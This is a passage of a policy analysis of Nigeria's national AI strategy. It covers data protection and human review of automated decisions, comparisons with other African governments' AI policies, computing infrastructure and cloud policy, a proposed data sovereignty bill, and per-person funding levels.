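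He overstated one point when he complained that the ethics pillar promises privacy as an outcome but leaves it, along with most data protection principles, out of its proposed measures. This is true of the pages he cites, but a guiding principle near the front of the draft covers privacy, consent and data minimisation, so the treatment of privacy is scattered more than absent. Elsewhere, the ministry suggests researching citizens' attitudes to privacy before making policy, which is odd a year after the Act came into force.

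Some of this carried over into the final text. Izuogu (2026), in *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy*, found that the 2025 strategy affirms the Act's principles but gives too little detail on how they apply to AI. His assessment carries some weight because he is listed as a contributor to the strategy. He wanted it to distinguish between the company that decides why personal data is used and the contractors that process it. He also wanted companies to check, before training a model on old records, whether that use is compatible with the reason they collected them. For example, a phone company could use its billing records to train a credit model, which its customers never expected.

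### Redress when AI gets it wrong

The right to a human decision is weaker in practice than on paper. Glory Chidera Madueke's analysis for African Arguments, *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (allAfrica, 2026), quotes the 2024 annual report of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. The commission found that many organisations seemed to ignore the requirement to involve a real human in decisions, a practice it called "quite notorious in credit scoring". It also strongly suspected that many people had been refused benefits without learning the real reason.

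Any system of redress that depends on complaints has a serious weakness, because a borrower who doesn't know that software refused her has no reason to ask for a human review. The commission could look for such cases itself, but that takes money, and in 2024 Babalola described it as "cash-starved" because the ministry and other agencies had not given it the funding the Act prescribes. The draft provides only for mediation or adjudication of disputes by the proposed regulator and does not mention compensation.

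Madueke argues that a human reviewer must be able to find out how the system reached its decision. If a government agency buys software from a company that keeps its workings secret, an official can approve the result without being able to check it. She recommends two measures that are more practical than anything in the draft's ethics pillar: contracts that let the government inspect the systems it buys, and public employees with the skills to test them.

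The right to human review under Section 37 also has limits. In May 2026 the government introduced GovGuide Nigeria, a chatbot that answers questions about public services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. If it wrongly told a widow that she did not qualify for a payment and she never applied, she would lose the money but probably have no right to human review, because no automated decision had been made about her.

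### How the other governments treat risk

Iluobe and Selvan compared AI strategies and policies from 13 countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and other public statements. They read each document in full and rated how prominent ethics, governance and risk management were in it. The table gives their ratings for the governments compared here. "Instrumental" means a document treats AI as a development tool that needs managing.

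| Government | Tone of the document | Safety in the document | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not rated |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |

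Nigeria earned its high rating partly for its formal risk assessment and risk categories, but the draft has no plan for dealing with most of those risks. Nigerian officials also emphasised safety less in public than in their document, while South African officials emphasised it more in public than in theirs.

Egypt's low rating may be unfair because some of its safeguards are outside the strategy. The country has a responsible AI charter and a separate governance framework, and its Centre for Responsible AI helps develop policy.

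The documents differ more in the harms they emphasise. Kenya's strategy lists job losses, the power of large platforms, and data colonialism, in which foreign companies take a country's data and keep most of the value. "Decoloniality" in Nigeria's draft may mean something similar, but Kenya's strategy presents data colonialism as a specific harm that a government could try to prevent. Rwanda's policy puts more emphasis on national security. Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy* reports research by Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye of University College Dublin, who traced this emphasis to the genocide and to a belief that controlling data can help prevent future threats.

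According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), the Continental AI Strategy groups risks by the harm they could do to African societies and calls for AI governance that respects African cultural values. Grouping risks this way helps a government decide what to worry about, but the EU's method of sorting uses works better for deciding which systems need approval.

The sampled strategies contain little discussion of loss of control or other catastrophic harms. Iluobe and Selvan separate near-term risks, such as disinformation and bias, from "structural" risks, which include concentrated power and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. They found almost no sustained discussion of structural risks. Nigeria's draft is a partial exception because it at least names several of them.

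In July, Eleanya (2026) reported in *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* that Nigeria had also overtaken Egypt and Kenya in a wider ranking, the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI. The index's first edition, in 2024, scored countries on government frameworks, government actions and the work of groups outside government. If the new edition uses similar criteria, publishing a strategy would raise a country's score even if lenders kept ignoring the right to human review. One contributor to Nigeria's 2025 strategy came from the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the index.

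### Did Nigeria copy its approach?

Critics often accuse African governments of copying foreign technology policies, and there is some evidence of this in Nigeria's draft. Six of its ten suggested ethical principles closely follow the wording of guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, including the phrase "technical robustness and safety". The EU list also includes human oversight, which the draft's ten principles omit. At least 11 of the draft's 25 risks match items it attributes to PwC and KPMG. This probably explains why a national strategy lists return on investment, a concern of company executives, as a risk.

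Borrowing foreign rules can be useful. Nigeria modelled its 2019 data protection regulation on EU law, sometimes almost word for word, but left out the safeguards on automated decisions, as Techpoint Africa notes. The 2023 Act added them, so Nigerians got their most useful legal protection against AI when their government moved closer to the European model. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026) describes a middle course called "glocalization", which means adapting global rules to local conditions. For Nigeria, that could mean testing credit software on market traders who have no payslips.

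Kiito Shilongo, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, told Techpoint Africa that copying worries her less than who takes part in the drafting. She said foreign development agencies often take part, while ordinary people may get a month to comment, compared with up to six months in the EU. Nigeria allowed more time than that, with feedback and reviews running until January 2025. But its list of contributors includes banks, technology companies and many academics and no trade union or consumer association, even though the strategy lists job losses as a risk.

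## Computing power, data sovereignty and funding

Several companies on the contributors' list sell computing power, so they had a direct interest in the draft's infrastructure pillar. The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy included four measures in that pillar.

| Measure in the draft | Purpose | Figure given | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National high-performance computing centres | Access for researchers, start-ups and businesses | None | Number of centres, processors, price of access |
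| Domestic AI chips and software | Less dependence on foreign technology | None | Which chips, and who would make them |
| Clean-energy AI clusters | Reliable power that leaves enough for households | Less than 50% from the national grid | Megawatts, energy source |
| "Pioneer status" tax breaks | Private investment in data centres | An increase within three years | Size of the tax break and of the increase |

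None of the four has a cost or a start date. The most important omission is probably the number of processors, because the term "national computing centre" could describe facilities of very different sizes. A university team could adapt an existing language model to Hausa with a few dozen AI processors, while companies that train leading models from scratch use tens of thousands.

The limit on grid power is more precise. A cluster that needs 10 megawatts would have to get more than 5 from other sources, day and night. Solar panels produce on average about a fifth of their maximum output, so an operator relying on solar for the rest would need at least 25 megawatts of panels, plus batteries. But the limit sets no minimum for clean energy, so a cluster running entirely on gas generators would meet it.

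Domestic chips are the least realistic part of the plan, and software is a better place to start. A factory for advanced chips costs more than $10 billion. Nigerian engineers could design chips for a foreign factory to make, which is much cheaper, but the country would still depend on that factory.

### The starting point

The ministry counted six data centres in Nigeria, run by five operators. It took the number from an online directory and gave no capacities, so a few racks of servers would count the same as a huge campus. Average download speeds were about 35 megabits per second in April 2024, compared with 93 worldwide. The Nigerian average comes from people who are online and test their connection, so it leaves out villages with no service. The ministry called the national broadband plan's goals of 25 megabits per second in cities and 10 in rural areas critical to AI, but the average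 was already above both, and meeting them would still leave Nigeria far behind the worldwide average.

Nigeria spends about 0.2% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.2% worldwide. Based on the draft's GDP figure of $477 billion, Nigeria spends roughly $950 million a year and would need to spend another $9.5 billion a year to match the world average. These sums cover all research, not just AI. The OECD entry on the 2025 strategy repeats the 0.2% figure and lists the same computing centres and clean-energy clusters as the draft, so the ministry kept at least those parts of the plan.

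The draft's appendix also describes two problems that make computing expensive in Nigeria. Power cuts interrupt the training of AI models, and the naira had lost over 70% of its value against the dollar in a year. Processors are priced in dollars, so this fall more than tripled their cost in naira. A budget set in naira could have become far too small before the equipment arrived. That is a good reason to set the budget in dollars, rather than to leave it out.

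### Google's advice and foreign partners

The ministry wanted Nigeria to depend less on foreign technology and on "virtual AI environments", which presumably means rented cloud computing. Yet it also endorsed *AI Sprinters*, a report from Google, which is one of the world's largest sellers of cloud computing. The report urges developing countries to adopt cloud-first policies, under which government offices consider renting computing capacity over the internet before buying their own servers.

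The two aims can both be met, because an office in Abuja could rent cloud services from a Nigerian provider. However, the draft does not distinguish between Nigerian and foreign providers, and its measures do not include a cloud-first policy.

At least 22 of the 151 entries (about one in seven) on the contributor list in NCAIR's copy of the 2025 strategy are from five foreign companies: Huawei, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google. The list doesn't record what anyone contributed, so it can't show whether these companies shaped the text. Awarri, the Nigerian company that worked with the government on its national language model, has four entries, so potential conflicts of interest are not limited to foreign companies.

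There is a good case for working with such companies. They have equipment, money and engineers that the Nigerian state lacks, and some of what they provide is useful to everyone. Google's WAXAL dataset, for example, has more than 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. It is open, so a Nigerian start-up can use it to build products that compete with Google's.

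Cloud credits are more of a concern. Google and the government set up a fund of NGN100 million, roughly $73,000 at 2026 exchange rates, for ten start-ups. According to NCAIR (2026), Google added up to $3.5 million in credits for its own cloud, almost fifty times the value of the cash. The credits are useful, but when they run out, a start-up has to pay Google's prices or rebuild its system elsewhere. The government could have reduced this risk by asking for support that start-ups could spend with any provider.

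### What Nigeria and its neighbours have built

NCAIR's two-year compilation counts $1.85 billion of AI-related investment commitments up to April 2026, including more than $1.6 billion for data centres. The three data centre projects with a price in its infrastructure chapter add up to only $507 million:

- Kasi Cloud's campus in Lagos, $250 million
- MTN's data centre, $235 million
- Equinix's new Lagos facility, $22 million

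Much of the rest may be real. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) lists another $360 million for facilities by Rack Centre and OADC. But NCAIR calls the $1.85 billion "committed" in one place and "total AI investment" in another, and promised facilities may not be built. Of the three projects above, MTN's had completed a first phase, while Equinix had announced its plans only in November 2025.

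NCAIR describes Kasi Cloud's campus as Nigeria's first 100-megawatt AI data centre. Data centres typically cost around $10 million per megawatt even without AI processors, so $250 million would pay for perhaps 25 megawatts. The 100 megawatts is therefore more likely the planned size than the capacity in use.

NCAIR's compilation has no entry for a national high-performance computing centre, the first measure in the draft's infrastructure pillar. NCAIR warns that the collection is incomplete, but it is very unlikely to have left out such a major project. Private companies were building data centres for their own customers, and university researchers who could not afford to rent capacity had benefited much less.

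Foreign companies and investors are also important in the other countries. Shehu and Onunwa's survey shows the position in October 2025:

| Country | Computing projects | Public money for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | €1.8 billion data centre in the new capital; $300 million chip and AI fund | No clear budget lines |
| Kenya | $1 billion pledge from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, including a geothermal-powered data centre | KSh152 billion plan to 2030, mainly for infrastructure |
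| Rwanda | Cassava Technologies' planned data centre in Kigali, with Nvidia | No budget line |
| South Africa | R5.4 billion pledge from Microsoft | R98.5 million in 2025/26 for digital research |

Kenya's geothermal plants produce power around the clock, so a data centre beside one needs far fewer batteries than a solar-powered cluster in Nigeria. Rwanda's project had produced "nothing concrete yet".

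### Language models

Nigeria has made more progress in language technology. In 2025 the government launched N-ATLAS (Nigerian Atlas for Languages & AI at Scale), a language model that supports Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. Egypt has a national model for Arabic, Karnak. Arabic has far more text online than any of the three Nigerian languages, so the Nigerian developers had less text to train their model on.

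NCAIR counts six very different systems as "homegrown language models". N-ATLAS is a general model, YarnGPT turns text into speech, and Wazobia NER picks out names of people and places. SabiYarn-125M has 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Small models can be useful because they run on cheap hardware, but the number of models is a poor guide to whether Nigeria could build a competitor to ChatGPT.

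The speech recordings may be more valuable than the models, because developers will replace today's models within a year or two and can train the next ones on the same recordings. Good data also lets Nigerians test whether a foreign model works well in Hausa before a ministry buys it. NCAIR reports over 6,000 hours of recordings, including about 2,500 from 2,865 speakers of four Nigerian languages and 1,800 from the NaijaVoices project.

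### Building, renting or sharing

A government that builds its own computing centre controls who uses it and where the data stays, but it also pays for the machines when they are idle. If researchers keep a centre busy only a quarter of the time, each hour of use costs about four times as much as it would at full use. AI processors also go out of date within a few years, so being slow to put them to use wastes money.

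Renting avoids those costs, and a start-up can stop paying when its project ends. The drawbacks are that bills are in dollars and the supplier can raise prices or withdraw. Local providers can help with some of these problems. BCN, a Nigerian company, and Zadara plan an AI cloud in Nigeria that many customers would share.

Countries could also share a computing centre. Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal could each pay a third of the cost and keep the machines busier than any of them could alone, but they would have to agree on which country's data law applies and whose work runs first. Senegal has discussed a regional computing hub with Meta. The African Union could encourage such arrangements, but its strategy is non-binding, so members would not have to pay.

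The largest proposal for pooling money is the Africa AI Fund in the 2025 Africa Declaration on AI. The fund has a target of $60 billion in public, private and philanthropic money, or about $40 for each of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people, but signing the declaration did not commit anyone to a particular share. Until contributors commit to specific amounts, no government can sensibly plan a computing centre around the fund.

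Nigeria has since chosen to rent most of its computing power, while trying to have more of it supplied locally. On 17 August 2026 it released its National Digital Cloud Policy. Templars' *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026) explains that all new federal systems must be cloud-first. Galaxy Backbone, the state-owned network company, would buy cloud services jointly for all federal bodies, and a fund would guarantee a basic level of demand. Investors could get import duty exemptions on servers and cooling equipment, a more definite offer than the tax breaks in the draft AI strategy.

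The policy's target is $250 million of private investment within 12 months and $750 million within 24. That is modest compared with the $1.6 billion that NCAIR had already counted for data centres in two years. The government may be counting only new projects that qualify for its incentives, or officials may not expect all of the earlier commitments to result in finished data centres.

### The data sovereignty bill

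A bill in the Senate would go much further. Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process data inside the country where it was collected. Nigeria has no single law that requires this for all data, as Chambers' *Data Localisation in Nigeria* explains, though several laws, industry rules and policies cover parts of the subject. The Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill would impose it on foreign digital companies. Adaramola sets out the main duties:

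- They would have to store and process Nigerian users' data in Nigeria, using local data centres or mirror servers.
- NITDA would have to approve every transfer of data abroad.
- Foreign companies that train AI on Nigerian data would pay 2% of their annual Nigerian revenue into a Nigeria AI Development Fund.
- AI companies operating in Nigeria would have to do at least 30% of their research using Nigerian data inside the country.

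Foreign data companies earning more than NGN10 billion would also pay a tariff under the bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nigerian Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill, 2025 (SB. 722)*. The bill has been before the Senate since 20 February 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Data localisation requirement in Nigerian Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill* lists it as under deliberation.

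The bill conflicts with the Data Protection Act. For example, a foreign taxi app might keep its Lagos passengers' trip records in Ireland. Under the Act, the company may do this without a regulator's prior permission if Ireland protects data well enough, suitable safeguards are in place, or one of the Act's exceptions applies. Under the bill, the records would have to stay in Nigeria unless NITDA approved the transfer. Adaramola advises companies to examine the purpose of each transfer and get approval where they need it. Companies that did so would comply with the bill, but the approval requirement would make the Act's simpler routes almost pointless for foreign firms.

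The bill also contradicts the cloud policy, under which commercial data can move freely. The policy has strict rules only for "sovereign" data, meaning federal government data and other regulated data that the government has designated. National security data would stay in Nigeria, encrypted with keys that the government controls. Sensitive health or financial records in this category would also be stored in Nigeria, but approved facilities elsewhere could process them. Public information could go anywhere. These rules still need the president's approval, and the Senate's bill would override them if it became law.

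The cloud policy's approach is better. A server in Lagos gives Nigeria little control if a foreign company owns it and holds the encryption keys, and forcing every foreign app to duplicate its servers could drive smaller apps out of the country. Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that local storage would create customers for Nigerian data centres, but the cloud policy tries to create that demand through government purchases, without putting the cost on foreign apps and their users.

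The 2% levy has a fairer aim, since foreign companies can profit from Nigerian speech and writing without paying for them. But the amount depends on a company's sales in Nigeria, not on how much Nigerian data it uses. A company with NGN50 billion in Nigerian revenue would owe NGN1 billion (about $730,000) however many Yoruba web pages it trained on, and a company with no Nigerian revenue would owe nothing.

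### What the plans cost

Kenya's plan is the most expensive of those with a stated cost. Shehu and Onunwa convert its KSh152 billion to about $1.1 billion. Spread over the six years from 2025 to 2030, that is $183 million a year, or about $3.20 a year for each of Kenya's roughly 57 million people. The table shows the same calculation for the other countries, using rounded populations.

| Country | Amount | Population | Dollars per person per year | Type of figure |
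|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $1.1 billion, 2025–2030 | 57 million | 3.20 | Announced budget |
| Rwanda | $76.5 million over five years | 14.5 million | 1.06 | Estimated need |
| Senegal | $46 million, 2024–2028 | 19 million | 0.48 | Costed plan |
| South Africa | About $5.5 million, 2025/26 | 64 million | 0.09 | Allocation for one year |
| Nigeria | None in the draft | 235 million | None | Funding heading left blank |

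The amounts governments have budgeted for a particular year are below ten cents per person, while the multi-year plans range from about 50 cents to more than three dollars per person a year. Ethiopia gave its AI institute about $7.7 million in its July 2025 budget, or about six cents per person. South Africa's allocation covers only one set of research programmes, so it understates what the state spends on AI. Shehu and Onunwa describe Kenya's money as committed, but the total runs to 2030 and still depends on parliament approving each year's budget.

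Nigeria's initial AI funding, $3.5 million in 2024, came from the UN agencies UNDP and UNESCO and from Meta, Google and Microsoft. It amounted to about one and a half cents per Nigerian. The European Union has since pledged $48 million for an AI programme in Nigeria, slightly more than the cost of Senegal's entire AI plan.

The Nigerian government has also announced spending outside the strategy. NCAIR lists NGN12 billion for six research clusters and over NGN30 billion for university centres that turn research into products. Together that is about $31 million, or 13 cents per person, and much of it will go to technologies other than AI.

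To match Senegal's modest rate, Nigeria would need about $114 million a year. The bill's 2% levy would raise that much only if foreign companies that train on Nigerian data had combined Nigerian revenue of $5.7 billion. The levy could supplement a public budget but is unlikely to replace one.

### Are the strategies ahead of their foundations?

Shehu and Onunwa gave Nigeria 18 points out of 24, the same as Senegal. Egypt got 20, Kenya and South Africa 19 each, and Rwanda 16. The two researchers credited Nigeria with language models, innovation hubs and using AI to map urban poverty, but funding was its weakest area.

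The scores are a poor guide to which countries can pay for their plans. Funding is one of twelve criteria, so if all of them count equally, a country with no budget loses at most two points. That helps explain how Nigeria finished ahead of Rwanda, which had at least estimated how much money it needed. Shehu and Onunwa scored Nigeria's 2024 draft, although the ministry had published the finished strategy a month before their report came out.

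The Global Center on AI Governance has asked whether African governments are focusing on AI too early, while their older digital plans remain unfulfilled. Its article on Kenya and Zambia praises Kenya for time-bound proposals such as AI hubs in special economic zones, and criticises the common habit of proposing an AI fund without a clear plan for implementing it. The researchers doubted that countries could attract enough capital, and worried that the need for it might weaken those countries' ethical standards. They also asked whose priorities foreign partners bring.

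Much of this applies to Nigeria, whose draft includes a national AI research fund with no specified amount. But some parts of the strategy depend less on better infrastructure than others. Recording Hausa speech or adapting an existing model can begin before the national grid improves. Electricity and fast internet would be worth paying for even if interest in AI faded, because clinics, schools and businesses need them too. The Center's warning is most convincing for domestic chips and large computing centres, which would be expensive to run on unreliable power and would lose their value quickly if few people could use them.
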